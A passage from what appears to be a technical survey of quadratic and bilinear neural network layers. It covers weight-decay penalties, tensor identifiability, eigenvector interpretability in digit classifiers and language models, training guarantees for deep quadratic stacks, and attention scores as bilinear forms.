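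Each training example supplies one equation for every output, so d(d+1)/2 examples in general position determine all k matrices, the same number as for one output. For d = 512, that is 131,328 examples. A layer with few hidden units may need fewer, because its matrices cannot vary independently.

### Weight decay on three matrices

When D is fixed, weight decay on L and R acts as a nuclear-norm penalty. When training also penalizes D, hidden unit j costs λ(|dⱼ|² + |lⱼ|² + |rⱼ|²), where dⱼ is column j of D. The unit's contribution to the function depends only on the product of the three vectors, so training can lengthen one and shorten another at no cost to the fit. The average of three positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean, so

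|d|² + |l|² + |r|² ≥ 3(|d||l||r|)^(2/3)

with equality when the three lengths are the same. If sⱼ = |dⱼ||lⱼ||rⱼ| is the strength of unit j, the whole layer pays 3λ Σⱼ sⱼ^(2/3). With D fixed, the same calculation with two vectors gives 2|l||r|, and the first power is what leads to the nuclear norm.

Because strength is raised to the power 2/3, the penalty is smaller when the same total strength is concentrated in fewer units. One unit of strength 1 has a penalty of 3λ, while eight units of strength 1/8 have a total penalty of 6λ. A penalty on the first power would be the same in both cases. The 2/3 power pushes more strongly toward few hidden units than the nuclear norm does, but the penalty is no longer convex, and it creates a new trap.

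Near zero, a unit's output is a product of three small weights. If all weights have size a, fitting the data can lower the loss by at most order a³, while weight decay adds order a². The point D = L = R = 0 is therefore a local minimum for every data set, every width and every positive λ. Consider one unit with d = l = r = a, one input and one example, x = 1 and y = 1. The penalized loss is (a³ − 1)² + 3λa². At λ = 0.1, it equals 1 at a = 0 and 0.29 at its global minimum, a ≈ 0.96. A small hill at a ≈ 0.1 separates the two minima, and a unit that starts below it decays to zero. Modular addition has the same threshold, below which a frequency in a neuron dies out. A unit with D fixed at 1 has no such hill, because its fit and its penalty are both quadratic in the weights.

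*Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* proves that training a quadratic network to global optimality with ordinary weight decay on both layers is NP-hard, even with one output. The reduction is from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The theorem on landscapes with output weights of 1 does not conflict with this result, because its penalty applies only to the hidden weights.

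### Two ways to make the penalty convex

For a hidden unit of fixed strength s = |d||l||r|, the cubic penalty |d|³ + |l|³ + |r|³ has a minimum of 3s, which is again linear in s. Minimizing Σⱼ sⱼ over all ways of building the tensor T from hidden units gives the nuclear norm of T.

Standard software computes the nuclear norm of a matrix quickly, but Friedland and Lim proved that even approximating the nuclear norm of a third-order tensor is NP-hard. Håstad proved in 1990 that computing the rank of a third-order tensor is NP-hard over the rational numbers, and Hillar and Lim extended this to the real numbers. These are worst-case results about general tensors. The weights of a layer already give one way to build its tensor from h units, but finding out whether fewer units would be enough is hard in general.

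*Neural Spectrahedra* avoids the difficulty with a different penalty. It fixes each neuron's weight vector at length 1 and penalizes the sum of the absolute values of all output weights. Training then becomes a convex semidefinite program that can be solved in polynomial time. For degree-two activations, the optimum needs at most 2(d + 1)k neurons.

This works for the square because the penalty splits into k separate nuclear norms, one for each matrix S_c. The penalty for output c is the sum of |D_cj| over the neurons, which is at least the nuclear norm of S_c. Giving each output its own neurons, the eigenvectors of its matrix, reaches this bound for all outputs at once. The split makes the program solvable, but it also removes the incentive to share neurons between outputs, and sharing is what distinguishes a layer with many outputs from a collection of single-output networks. For example,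 if four outputs use the same direction with strength 1, the penalty is 4 whether they share one neuron or use four separate ones. A penalty on the Euclidean length of dⱼ would be 2 for the shared neuron.

Pearce and colleagues use a method that takes less computation. They flatten T into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then apply the ordinary singular value decomposition. Each component is a direction in the output space together with an interaction matrix, which they decompose further into eigenvectors. In a digit classifier, the strongest component separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. However, each component includes a whole interaction matrix and does not correspond to any hidden unit.

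### When the hidden units are unique

With one output, rotating the neurons of a quadratic network leaves the function unchanged, so no amount of data can identify them. Adding a second output, which turns the matrix into a tensor, can remove this ambiguity.

Take the earlier teacher with neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1), which adds the two squares, and give it a second output that weights them 1 and 3. The interaction matrices are

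S₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and S₂ = [[4, 3], [3, 3]]

The product S₁⁻¹S₂ = [[1, 0], [2, 3]] has eigenvalues 1 and 3, each the ratio of one neuron's two output weights. The corresponding eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each is perpendicular to one of the neurons. The neurons therefore point along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −1), and (1, 0), which is perpendicular to (0, 1). The eigenvectors of S₁ alone match neither neuron.

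Kruskal gave a general condition in 1977. Write a third-order tensor as a sum of h terms, each the product of three vectors, and collect the vectors into three matrices A, B and C with h columns each. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number q such that every choice of q columns is linearly independent. If

k-rank(A) + k-rank(B) + k-rank(C) ≥ 2h + 2

then no other sum of h terms gives the same tensor, apart from reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within each one. For the teacher above, all three k-ranks are 2 and h = 2, so both sides equal 6. A single matrix corresponds to a tensor with one output, whose output weights have k-rank 1. The left side is then at most 1 + 2h, so the condition never holds.

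For a quadratic network with 512 inputs and 512 outputs and weights in general position, the condition holds for up to 767 neurons. It never holds for a bilinear layer rewritten as pairs of quadratic neurons, because the two neurons in a pair have opposite output weights, so the output matrix has k-rank 1.

The method of the two-neuron example still works if h is at most d/2 and the weights are in general position. Let S_u and S_v be the interaction matrices of two output directions u and v. On the space spanned by all the rows lⱼ and rⱼ, the matrix S_u⁻¹S_v has one eigenvalue for each hidden unit, and each eigenvalue has a two-dimensional eigenspace, so the eigenspaces separate the units. The part of S_u that belongs to unit j corresponds to a multiple of the product (lⱼᵀx)(rⱼᵀx). This product splits into two linear factors in only one way, up to their order and scale, so the function determines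 every hidden unit.

This limit is 256 units for d = 512, an eighth of the language model's 2,048. Counting weights suggests that uniqueness could hold for much wider layers, but neither argument proves it for a layer with 2,048 units. Where uniqueness holds, any other layer of the same width that computes the same function must have the same hidden units, but this does not show that those units are easier to understand than eigenvectors.

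### Ten outputs: handwritten digits

Image classifiers are the best-documented test of how much of the one-output theory holds with many outputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a model with an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and a final linear map on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They used AdamW with weight decay and added Gaussian noise to the images. The final map has one direction for each of the ten classes, which gives ten interaction matrices. A shorter predecessor, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), used a layer with 300 inputs and 300 hidden units.

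For each digit, only a few of the several hundred eigenvalues were large. The eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues looked like a whole digit or a typical stroke. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. For clothing, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

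The one-output theory does not cover this model, though it would predict few large eigenvalues in a model trained with weight decay. Training changed the output weights, so the penalty was not the nuclear norm. The embedding and the final map were also trained, and AdamW's weight decay is not exactly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. The tendency of weight decay to remove weak directions does carry over. Pearce and colleagues tested this directly and found that stronger weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors.

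Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors for a digit had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with larger models at the upper end. In the predecessor paper, roughly the first five eigenvectors for each digit in one 300-dimensional model had a similarity of about 0.9 with their best matches in another. When the second model had only 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.5 to 0.6. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space typically have a cosine similarity of 0.04.

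This agreement is strong, but weaker than the theory predicts for one output. With fixed output weights, enough width and weight decay, the penalized loss is convex in S. If its minimum is unique, every run that reaches it ends at the same matrix, and the similarity should be 1. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26°, and 0.8 is 37°. Incomplete training, the many outputs and a penalty that is no longer convex could explain the gap, among other causes, and the experiments do not separate them.

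The training set does not determine the matrices, because a matrix over 784 pixels has 307,720 independent entries and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. All the runs used the same images, so their agreement does not show that the shared eigenvectors reflect digits in general. For example, the eigenvectors of models trained without noise gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, where hardly any digit has ink. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors alone to construct a faint adversarial pattern on pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding it to the images made the model misclassify them far more often than adding a random pattern did.

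The loss function also leaves some freedom in the interaction matrices. In a ten-output classifier trained with cross-entropy, the probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs. Adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change every eigenvector. Only weight decay and the course of training determine this shared part. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices before decomposing them would remove the ambiguity. Pearce and colleagues avoided it in their puzzle with two answers by decomposing the difference between the two outputs.

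They also found that the small eigenvalues hardly affect the model's answers. In the predecessor paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only the ten eigenvalues of largest magnitude for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The later experiments gave similar curves for models of different sizes. If the training images resembled Gaussian noise, the one-output theory would predict this, because the change in a score would depend only on the sizes of the deleted eigenvalues. For real images, deleting eigenvalue λᵢ changes the score by λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)², so a small eigenvalue can still matter if many images have a large component along vᵢ. Deletions also lower accuracy only when they put a wrong digit first, so a truncated model can stay accurate even if its scores change considerably.

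### What noisy inputs do to the spectrum

Noise on the inputs acts differently from weight decay, and we can calculate its effect. Add independent Gaussian noise ξ with variance σ² to every coordinate of x. The output becomes

(x + ξ)ᵀS(x + ξ) = xᵀSx + 2xᵀSξ + ξᵀSξ

The middle term has mean zero and variance 4σ²xᵀS²x. The last term has mean σ² tr S and variance 2σ⁴ tr S². Their covariance is zero because it involves only odd powers of the noise. So the noise shifts the output by σ² tr S and adds a variance of

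4σ²xᵀS²x + 2σ⁴ tr S²

With squared loss, this variance adds to the average loss on each example. It penalizes the squared eigenvalues of S, as a ridge penalty does, so it shrinks eigenvalues without setting them to zero. It even favours spreading a function over more directions, so it cannot explain a lower rank. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 contributes 1 to tr S², while four eigenvalues of ¼ together contribute only ¼.

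Pearce and colleagues report contradictory effects of noise. In their main text, they state that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum. In the appendix they cite for this, they measure the effective number of eigenvalues by (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ² and find that noise increases it, while weight decay decreases it. The calculation supports the appendix. For the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0.2, this measure is 1.76. Dividing all three by the same number, as a plain ridge penalty would, leaves it unchanged, while soft thresholding at 0.5 reduces it to 1.38.

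Noise does explain why the eigenvectors look cleaner. Suppose the best eigenvalue in a direction v would be λ without noise, and let q be the average of (vᵀx)² over the images. If we treat vᵀx as Gaussian, look at one direction at a time and let a bias absorb the shift in the mean, noise reduces the eigenvalue to

λ · 3q²/(3q² + 4σ²q + 2σ⁴)

Pearce and colleagues report an average digit size of about 0.3 and use noise of size 0.5 by default, so the noise in an average pixel has about 2.8 times the power of the signal. A direction that reads one such pixel keeps about 10% of its eigenvalue, while one that captures a quarter of the whole image's power keeps 98%. Noise therefore suppresses patterns on isolated or rarely used pixels and leaves broad strokes almost unchanged. This fits the observation in the appendix that input noise, not weight decay, determines how sparse the top eigenvectors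 are.

The classifiers used cross-entropy, for which this is only an approximation. To second order, the noise adds p(1 − p)/2 times the variance of each output's score to the loss, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that class, plus terms from correlations between outputs. Because p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model is confident, the penalty weakens as training succeeds and acts mostly on images that are hard to classify.

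In the predecessor paper, the noise was added at every layer, with a standard deviation one third that of the layer's input. Noise alone raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34% and removed the large weights at the edge of the image. Weight decay alone made the eigenvectors smoother but lowered accuracy. With both, accuracy was the same as without regularization, and the eigenvectors were the easiest to interpret.

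### Evidence from language models

Unlike a ten-class classifier, a language model has no small set of classes to supply output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features are learned from data, so the analysis no longer uses the weights alone.

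Pearce and colleagues showcase a feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The feature responds to words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negation and for negative sentiment interact strongly with each other and almost not at all with themselves, so the output is large only when both are present. The two eigenvectors alone reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66 on the inputs where it is active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this example by hand.

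They also tested many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. These figures exclude inputs on which the feature is inactive, where the correlation is generally lower. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variance, so one eigenvector captures the general trend in a typical feature's activity but misses much of the variation.

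The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training it for 16 times as many steps reduced its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15, but raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59. The bilinear layer was the same throughout, so how low its rank appears depends heavily on which output directions one examines.

Even a good eigenvector can have more than one meaning. In a one-layer model, the predecessor paper decomposed the output for the word "swim" after subtracting the average of other verbs. One eigenvector responded to water animals as sentence subjects. The strongest positive one responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that eigenvectors are perpendicular, while related features in a language model need not be.

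## Stacked quadratic layers: training guarantees for deep networks

A quadratic layer doubles the polynomial degree of its input. The first layer computes quadratic forms of the network's input, and the second squares weighted sums of these, which gives polynomials of degree four. A stack of L layers therefore computes polynomials of degree 2^L. Bilinear layers also double the degree. The table lists the numbers of coefficients and weights for 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units per layer, as in Pearce and colleagues' language model.

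| Layers | Degree | Coefficients of one output | Weights in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9.4 million |

Each training example still gives one linear equation in the coefficients, but nobody can solve for 2.9 billion of them, let alone 10¹⁷. A stack can also represent only a small, curved part of the space of polynomials, so it doesn't help that the loss is convex over the whole space. Suppose the first layer computes sx², the second squares the result, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The loss is (s² − 1)², which is 0 at s = 1 and s = −1 but 1 at s = 0, halfway between them. The loss is therefore not convex in the first layer's interaction matrix, even with the second layer held fixed.

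If we treat the products xⱼxₖ as the inputs of a larger quadratic form, the matrix of this form is no longer unique. For example, x₁²x₂² is both the product of x₁² and x₂², which gives a matrix of rank 2, and the square of x₁x₂, which gives a matrix of rank 1. The rank, eigenvalues and nuclear norm therefore depend on how the function is written, so the theory of weight decay for one layer does not carry over. We can still compare two stacks exactly by working through their weights layer by layer, but a proof about training needs a different approach. The known results each have different limitations.

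### Layers wide enough to reach every polynomial

Kazemipour and colleagues make the layers so wide that the stack can compute every polynomial of degree 2^L. For two layers, the idea goes as follows. Let z be the list of first-layer outputs, and suppose that they span all the products xⱼxₖ. Suppose also that the second layer's weight vectors span the space of z and that its output weights are not zero. At a point of zero slope, the second layer then satisfies

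Σᵢ rᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ = 0

where rᵢ is again the residual. This is the one-layer condition M = 0 with z in place of x. Because z spans all products of two inputs, the residuals are uncorrelated with every product of four inputs. That is the optimality condition for linear regression on all degree-four terms, so the point is a global minimum. The orthogonality penalty from their one-layer result is meant to preserve the two spanning conditions during training.

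The theorem holds for any data, but it requires very large widths. With two layers, the first needs d² outputs and d³ quadratic neurons to compute them. For d = 512, that is 262,144 outputs and 134 million neurons. With three layers, the first needs d⁴ outputs, about 69 billion. Kazemipour and colleagues call this growth prohibitive in practice and point out that such a network amounts to linear regression on terms of degree 2^L.

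The printed proof also appears to be wrong in assuming that the first layer's outputs have rank d² in the two-layer network and d⁴ in the three-layer one. A quadratic layer with d inputs has at most d(d+1)/2 independent outputs. The two-layer case looks repairable, since its argument needs only that many. The three-layer argument would need widths that grow with depth, but the theorem's widths shrink.

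Kazemipour and colleagues trained two-layer stacks with Adam on synthetic data with 9 inputs and on pairs of handwritten digits (4 against 7, and 3 against 8) reduced to 11 inputs. A degree-four polynomial in 11 variables has only 1,001 coefficients, so they could compute the true optimum by least squares. The stacks reached it with many fewer first-layer outputs than the theorem requires, which is 81 for 9 inputs and 121 for 11. Kazemipour and colleagues have no explanation for this but suspect a connection with the typical rank of symmetric tensors.

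### A trained quadratic layer on fixed features

Another way to keep the one-layer theory is to train only the top layer. In *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020) pass the input through one hidden layer with fixed random weights. They whiten the resulting features, making them uncorrelated and giving them equal variance, and feed them to a trainable quadratic model. Each neuron of this model squares a weighted sum of the features, and a fixed random gate switches it on or off depending on the input. The model is the second-order term in the expansion of a wide network around its initial weights.

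Because the features are fixed, the model is quadratic in its trainable weights, and the loss landscape is benign. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough neurons and a penalty on the fourth power of each neuron's weight norm, every point with zero gradient and no negative curvature has a loss of at most a constant times the best loss, plus a small error.

The targets are sums of a few terms (βᵀx)^p of degree p ≥ 4, with inputs on the unit sphere. The model needs on the order of d^⌈p/2⌉ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while the best known bound for the same model on the raw input is d^(p−1). For p = 4 and d = 512, this is about 262,000 examples against 134 million, ignoring constants. The gain comes from dividing the degree between the layers. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate (βᵀx)², and the quadratic neuron squares it. On the raw input, the trained weights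 contribute only degree 2, and the random gates have to provide the rest.

This compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that the raw-input model needs d^(p−1) examples. Chen and colleagues do have a lower bound for the first-order term of the expansion, which is a kernel method. In the infinite-width limit, this kernel method needs on the order of d^p examples, with or without the random features. So in this setting the extra layer helps only if the layer above it is at least quadratic in its weights. The number of examples still grows quickly with depth. A target of degree 8 takes about d⁴ examples, because the lower layer never learns which directions matter.

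### Training all the layers

The main positive result for a stack in which several layers learn comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*. Their network starts with the input and a fixed layer that squares each coordinate and subtracts the mean. From layer 2 on, each layer squares weighted sums of earlier layers' outputs, so layer ℓ computes polynomials of degree 2^ℓ. A layer reads the one directly below it and, from layer 3 on, at least one layer three or more steps down, but never the one two steps down. The network's output is

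f(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · (sum of the outputs of layer ℓ), for ℓ = 2, …, L

where the number α_ℓ is the strength of layer ℓ. The targets have the same form as the network. They are narrow, with widths that never increase from one layer to the next, and the singular values of their weight matrices lie within fixed limits. Their strengths have to fall with depth. In the simplest version of the theorem,

α_(ℓ+1)/α_ℓ ≤ d^(−1/C^ℓ)

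for a whole number C of at least 3. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap. With d = 512 and C = 3, layer 3 may be at most half as strong as layer 2, and layer 4 at most 0.79 times as strong as layer 3.

**Why lower layers learn the wrong thing first.** A layer that trains alone fits the whole target as well as its degree allows, including the parts that belong to higher layers. This is easy to see with one Gaussian input. The best fit of degree four to x⁴ + αx⁸ is

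(1 + 210α)x⁴ − 840αx² + 315α

With α = 0.0001, the x⁸ term varies about 70 times less than x⁴, but it still changes the coefficient of x⁴ to 1.021 and adds an x² term that the target doesn't contain. These errors carry over to any higher layer that builds on this result.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the repair with the target

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

Layer 2 should learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, and layer 3 should combine them with x₃ and x₄. But for some input distributions, the best that layer 2 can do alone is (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)². Layer 3 then uses these features to fit α[((x₁² + αx₃²)² + x₃)² + …]. The error inside the brackets is of order α and is multiplied by the α in front, so the part of the target that the two layers together cannot yet fit shrinks from order α to order α². Layer 2, which is still training, now has less to overfit, and its error shrinks from αx₃² to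 about α²x₃². The next round reduces it to α³x₃², and so on.

The table shows this for α = 0.1 at the input x₁ = x₃ = 1, x₂ = x₄ = 0, where layer 2 should output 1 and layer 3 should output 0.4.

| Error inside layer 2's neuron | Output of layer 2 | Output of layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1x₃² | 1.210 | 0.488 |
| 0.01x₃² | 1.020 | 0.408 |
| 0.001x₃² | 1.002 | 0.401 |

Their general theorem has the same form. When the first ℓ layers have learned the target up to error ε, the error in the features of a lower layer ℓ′ is at most of order (α_(ℓ+1) + ε)/α_ℓ′. Training another layer replaces α_(ℓ+1) with the smaller α_(ℓ+2), so the lower features improve. Without the information gap, the error that layer ℓ passes upward would not shrink on the way, and the loop would not converge.

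**Why the network needs extra neurons.** The neurons (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 and (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5 also add up to x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. Training could produce them in layer 2, because that layer's loss depends only on the sum. But no weighted sum of these two neurons equals x₁⁴, so layer 3 could never produce the product x₁⁴x₃. A single quadratic network has the same rotation ambiguity, but here it matters because the next layer needs the individual terms. Allen-Zhu and Li solve the problem with more neurons and random starting weights. Three neurons of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)² with random a and b span x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴, so layer 3 can form any combination of these terms.

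### The training procedure and its cost

The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with several additions. All layers start at zero. Each layer begins training when the loss falls below that layer's threshold, while the layers below it continue to train. Each layer learns with a wide set of weights and uses a narrow copy to feed the layers above. A penalty keeps the two close together. A singular value decomposition initializes the narrow copy and sets its width. During training, the activation is a square that levels off for large inputs, and small random noise helps the weights escape saddle points. A grid search finds the strengths α_ℓ and the pattern of connections.

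With probability at least 0.99, the trained network has an average squared error of at most ε². The number of examples, the number of neurons and the running time are all polynomial in d/ε, although the simple version of the theorem does not specify the exponent. Any kernel method needs on the order of d^(2^(L−1)) examples, even if each layer of the target has a single neuron. For three layers and d = 512, that is about 69 billion examples. Allen-Zhu and Li know of no other simple algorithm that learns these targets in polynomial time.

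The theorem is asymptotic and requires L to grow more slowly than log log d. The simple version limits the width of the target's layer 2 to d^(1/81), so a target with even two neurons in that layer requires an input dimension d of at least 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. The introduction gives a rougher limit of d^(1/4), which is between four and five neurons for d = 512. The result is better evidence for a mechanism than for how a network of realistic size will behave.

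There is some evidence for the mechanism in ordinary ReLU networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first nine layers of a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, then trained the remaining layers. Accuracy was 69.8% when they froze the first nine layers in the second stage and 79.9% when they let the last eight of those nine keep training. Training all layers together gave 79.3%. The corrected weights had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the uncorrected ones, so the correction was small, as the theory predicts. They also found diminishing returns from depth on CIFAR-10. A network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of images correctly, and going from depth 7 to depth 8 added less than 1%.

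### Targets that shallow networks cannot learn

A more recent result shows that depth can be necessary. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study inputs whose coordinates are random signs, +1 or −1. For eight inputs, one of their targets is

f(x) = (1/√3)[½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂⋯x₈]

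Each level multiplies pairs from the level below, and each accounts for a third of the variance. With d inputs there are log₂ d levels.

They prove that for large d, no network of constant depth and polynomial width can approximate such a target if its activations are smooth and its weight matrices are not too large. Polynomials of degree far below √d can approximate any such network, but at least a third of the target's variance lies in terms of degree √d or more. The argument is simpler for a constant number L of quadratic layers, because such a network is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2^L.

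A network with log₂ d + 1 layers learns the target one layer at a time. Each layer forms all products of up to two features already found, fits the coefficient of each product in turn and discards products with small coefficients. For 512 inputs, each layer checks at most 523,777 products, compared with about 10¹⁷ possible products of eight different inputs. The method works because every intermediate product also appears in the target, so the labels carry information about each level. The bound on the number of examples is polynomial but grows like d¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors.

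Allen-Zhu and Li argued that training layer by layer would probably fail on their targets. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' result because the inputs differ. With random signs, different products of inputs are uncorrelated, so x₁x₂x₃x₄ does not distort a low layer's fit to x₁x₂. With Gaussian inputs, x⁸ is correlated with x⁴, and backward correction is necessary. Ren and colleagues leave ordinary end-to-end training as an open problem.

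Other recent work simplifies the problem in different ways. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) mentions a 2026 theorem by Amit Daniely in which the training algorithm receives the correct intermediate results. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies three-layer networks that learn to reduce the input's dimension in steps, and compares layer-by-layer with joint training in experiments.

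### Whether the function determines the layers

Even if training succeeds, many different stacks may compute the same function. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies when the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons. It shows that, for almost all choices of weights, only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give the same deep network function if each pair of neighbouring layers has this property on a suitably reduced number of inputs. For quadratic activations, this holds if the widths never increase and there are at least two outputs. With one output, the last layer's neurons can be rotated without changing the function, as in a single quadratic network.

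This property fails if any hidden layer has even one more neuron than it needs, because infinitely many sets of weights then compute the same function. With quadratic activations, this always happens when a layer has more than d(d+1)/2 neurons, where d is the width of the layer before it. Kazemipour and colleagues' network has d³ neurons in its first layer, far above this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li also need spare neurons, and they prove that the learned features match the target's only up to a rotation within each layer. So far, the proofs that deep training succeeds rely on the extra width that makes individual neurons ambiguous.

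A function with only finitely many decompositions can still have more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One stack squares x₁ and x₂, forms the sum and the difference of the squares, and squares these. Another starts with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂² and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring gives (x₁² + x₂²)² and 4x₁²x₂², and subtracting the second from the first gives (x₁² − x₂²)². A researcher who reads the first layer's weights would find different features in the two stacks, although they compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost all weights are unique under their conditions, but they have no proof for deep networks.

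### Checking the assumptions on text

A stack of bilinear layers in a language model differs from all these networks, but some of the assumptions can be tested on it.

| Assumption | Result | Bilinear stack trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| d² outputs from the first of two layers | Kazemipour and colleagues | Fails: 512 outputs instead of 262,144 |
| Fixed random lower layer | Chen and colleagues | Fails in a fully trained model |
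| Inputs of random signs | Ren and colleagues | Fails |
| No layer reads the one two steps down | Allen-Zhu and Li | Fails: each layer reads the sum of all earlier outputs |
| Strengths that fall with depth | Allen-Zhu and Li | Measurable |
| Inputs that vary along every polynomial of degree up to 2^L | Allen-Zhu and Li | Testable for degrees 1 and 2 |
| A narrow target network | Allen-Zhu and Li | Not testable |
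| Finitely many equivalent sets of weights | Usevich and colleagues | Testable numerically in small models |

One could measure the strengths by training stacks of one, two, three and more layers on the same text and comparing their losses, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for images.

The condition on the inputs requires that no polynomial with large coefficients be close to zero across the data. It fails for a stack that reads only the current token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible inputs, but a quadratic form in 512 variables has 131,328 coefficients, so at least 81,328 independent quadratic forms are zero on every token. Attention produces many more distinct inputs by mixing in earlier tokens. Whether that is enough at degree 2 depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a 131,328 × 131,328 matrix of averages, which takes up about 69 gigabytes in single precision. At degree 4 the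 matrix would have 2.9 billion rows.

Allen-Zhu and Li also assume that polynomials of the input rarely take values far from their average. Sparse features fit this assumption poorly. If a feature is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its mean fourth power is 1,000 times the square of its mean square, while for a zero-mean Gaussian variable the ratio is 3. One can measure this ratio for the features of a trained model. High ratios for a few features are enough to show that the theorem's constants would be very large, but low ratios for some features don't show that other polynomials satisfy the assumption.

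No one can check whether text comes from a narrow network of the required form. Allen-Zhu and Li partly avoid this question with a version of the theorem that doesn't require the labels to come from such a network. In that version, the trained network's error is at most slightly higher than that of the best network in the class. But the theorem covers regression and binary classification, not a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, and it doesn't show how low the best network's error would be.

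Identifiability is easier to examine because it depends only on the network. The widths alone are not an obstacle, since Usevich and colleagues quote a limit of 130,816 neurons for the wider layers that follow a narrowest layer of 512. However, their theorem assumes weights in general position, while in a bilinear stack the paired quadratic neurons have opposite output weights and the weights from one hidden layer to the next pass through only 512 dimensions.

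One can test the property directly in a small trained model by computing how the outputs on many inputs respond to a small change in each weight, then counting the combinations of changes that have no effect. The known rescalings and changes of basis account for a fixed number of these. Any others suggest that the weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing the function. Using random inputs tests the function itself, while using activations from real text shows how much of the weights the data can determine.

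## Attention layers analysed as matrix recovery

An attention score depends on the layer's weight matrices in almost the same way that a quadratic network's output depends on its weights.

### The score as a bilinear form

Let x₁, …, x_T be the vectors at the T positions of a text. An attention head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K with r rows each, where r is the head dimension. Its score for positions i and j is

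sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ

The softmax turns the scores of position i into positive weights that sum to 1. The head transforms each position with a value matrix and outputs the weighted average of the results. The score is linear in the product B = QᵀK, so every observed score gives one linear equation in the entries of B. For d = 512, B has 262,144 entries, but if r = 64, its rank is at most 64 and it has 61,440 free parameters.

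The antisymmetric part of the matrix has no effect in a quadratic network, but it does affect attention, because xᵢ and xⱼ are different vectors and sᵢⱼ need not equal sⱼᵢ. In a tied head, which uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, this part is zero. The score is then xᵢᵀSxⱼ with S = WᵀW, and the score of a position with itself is the output of a quadratic network with output weights 1. By the same argument as before, weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm of S in a tied head and of QᵀK in an untied one.

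Most theory covers tied heads, but language models do not use them. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined all 9,512 heads of 14 language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Mistral. In every head, the symmetric part of B had exactly r positive and r negative eigenvalues. The identity that turns a bilinear unit into two quadratic neurons explains why:

(Qx)·(Kx) = ¼|Qx + Kx|² − ¼|Qx − Kx|²

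Each of the two terms contributes r squares. O'Desky proves that the count is exact whenever the rows of Q and K are linearly independent, which holds for almost all weights when r is at most d/2. A tied head has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot represent these heads. With several tokens the restriction is severe, since a tied head always gives every token a nonnegative score with itself.

### One tied head trained on Gaussian tokens

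*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) extends the error formula for quadratic networks to a tied softmax head. Each input is T independent Gaussian vectors. A teacher with a positive semidefinite matrix S₀ computes all the scores, subtracts their means, adds noise and applies the softmax. The label is either the attention weights or the sequence of vectors averaged with those weights, with the value matrix set to the identity. For large d, the two versions should give the same results. The student trains its own W on the squared error with weight decay.

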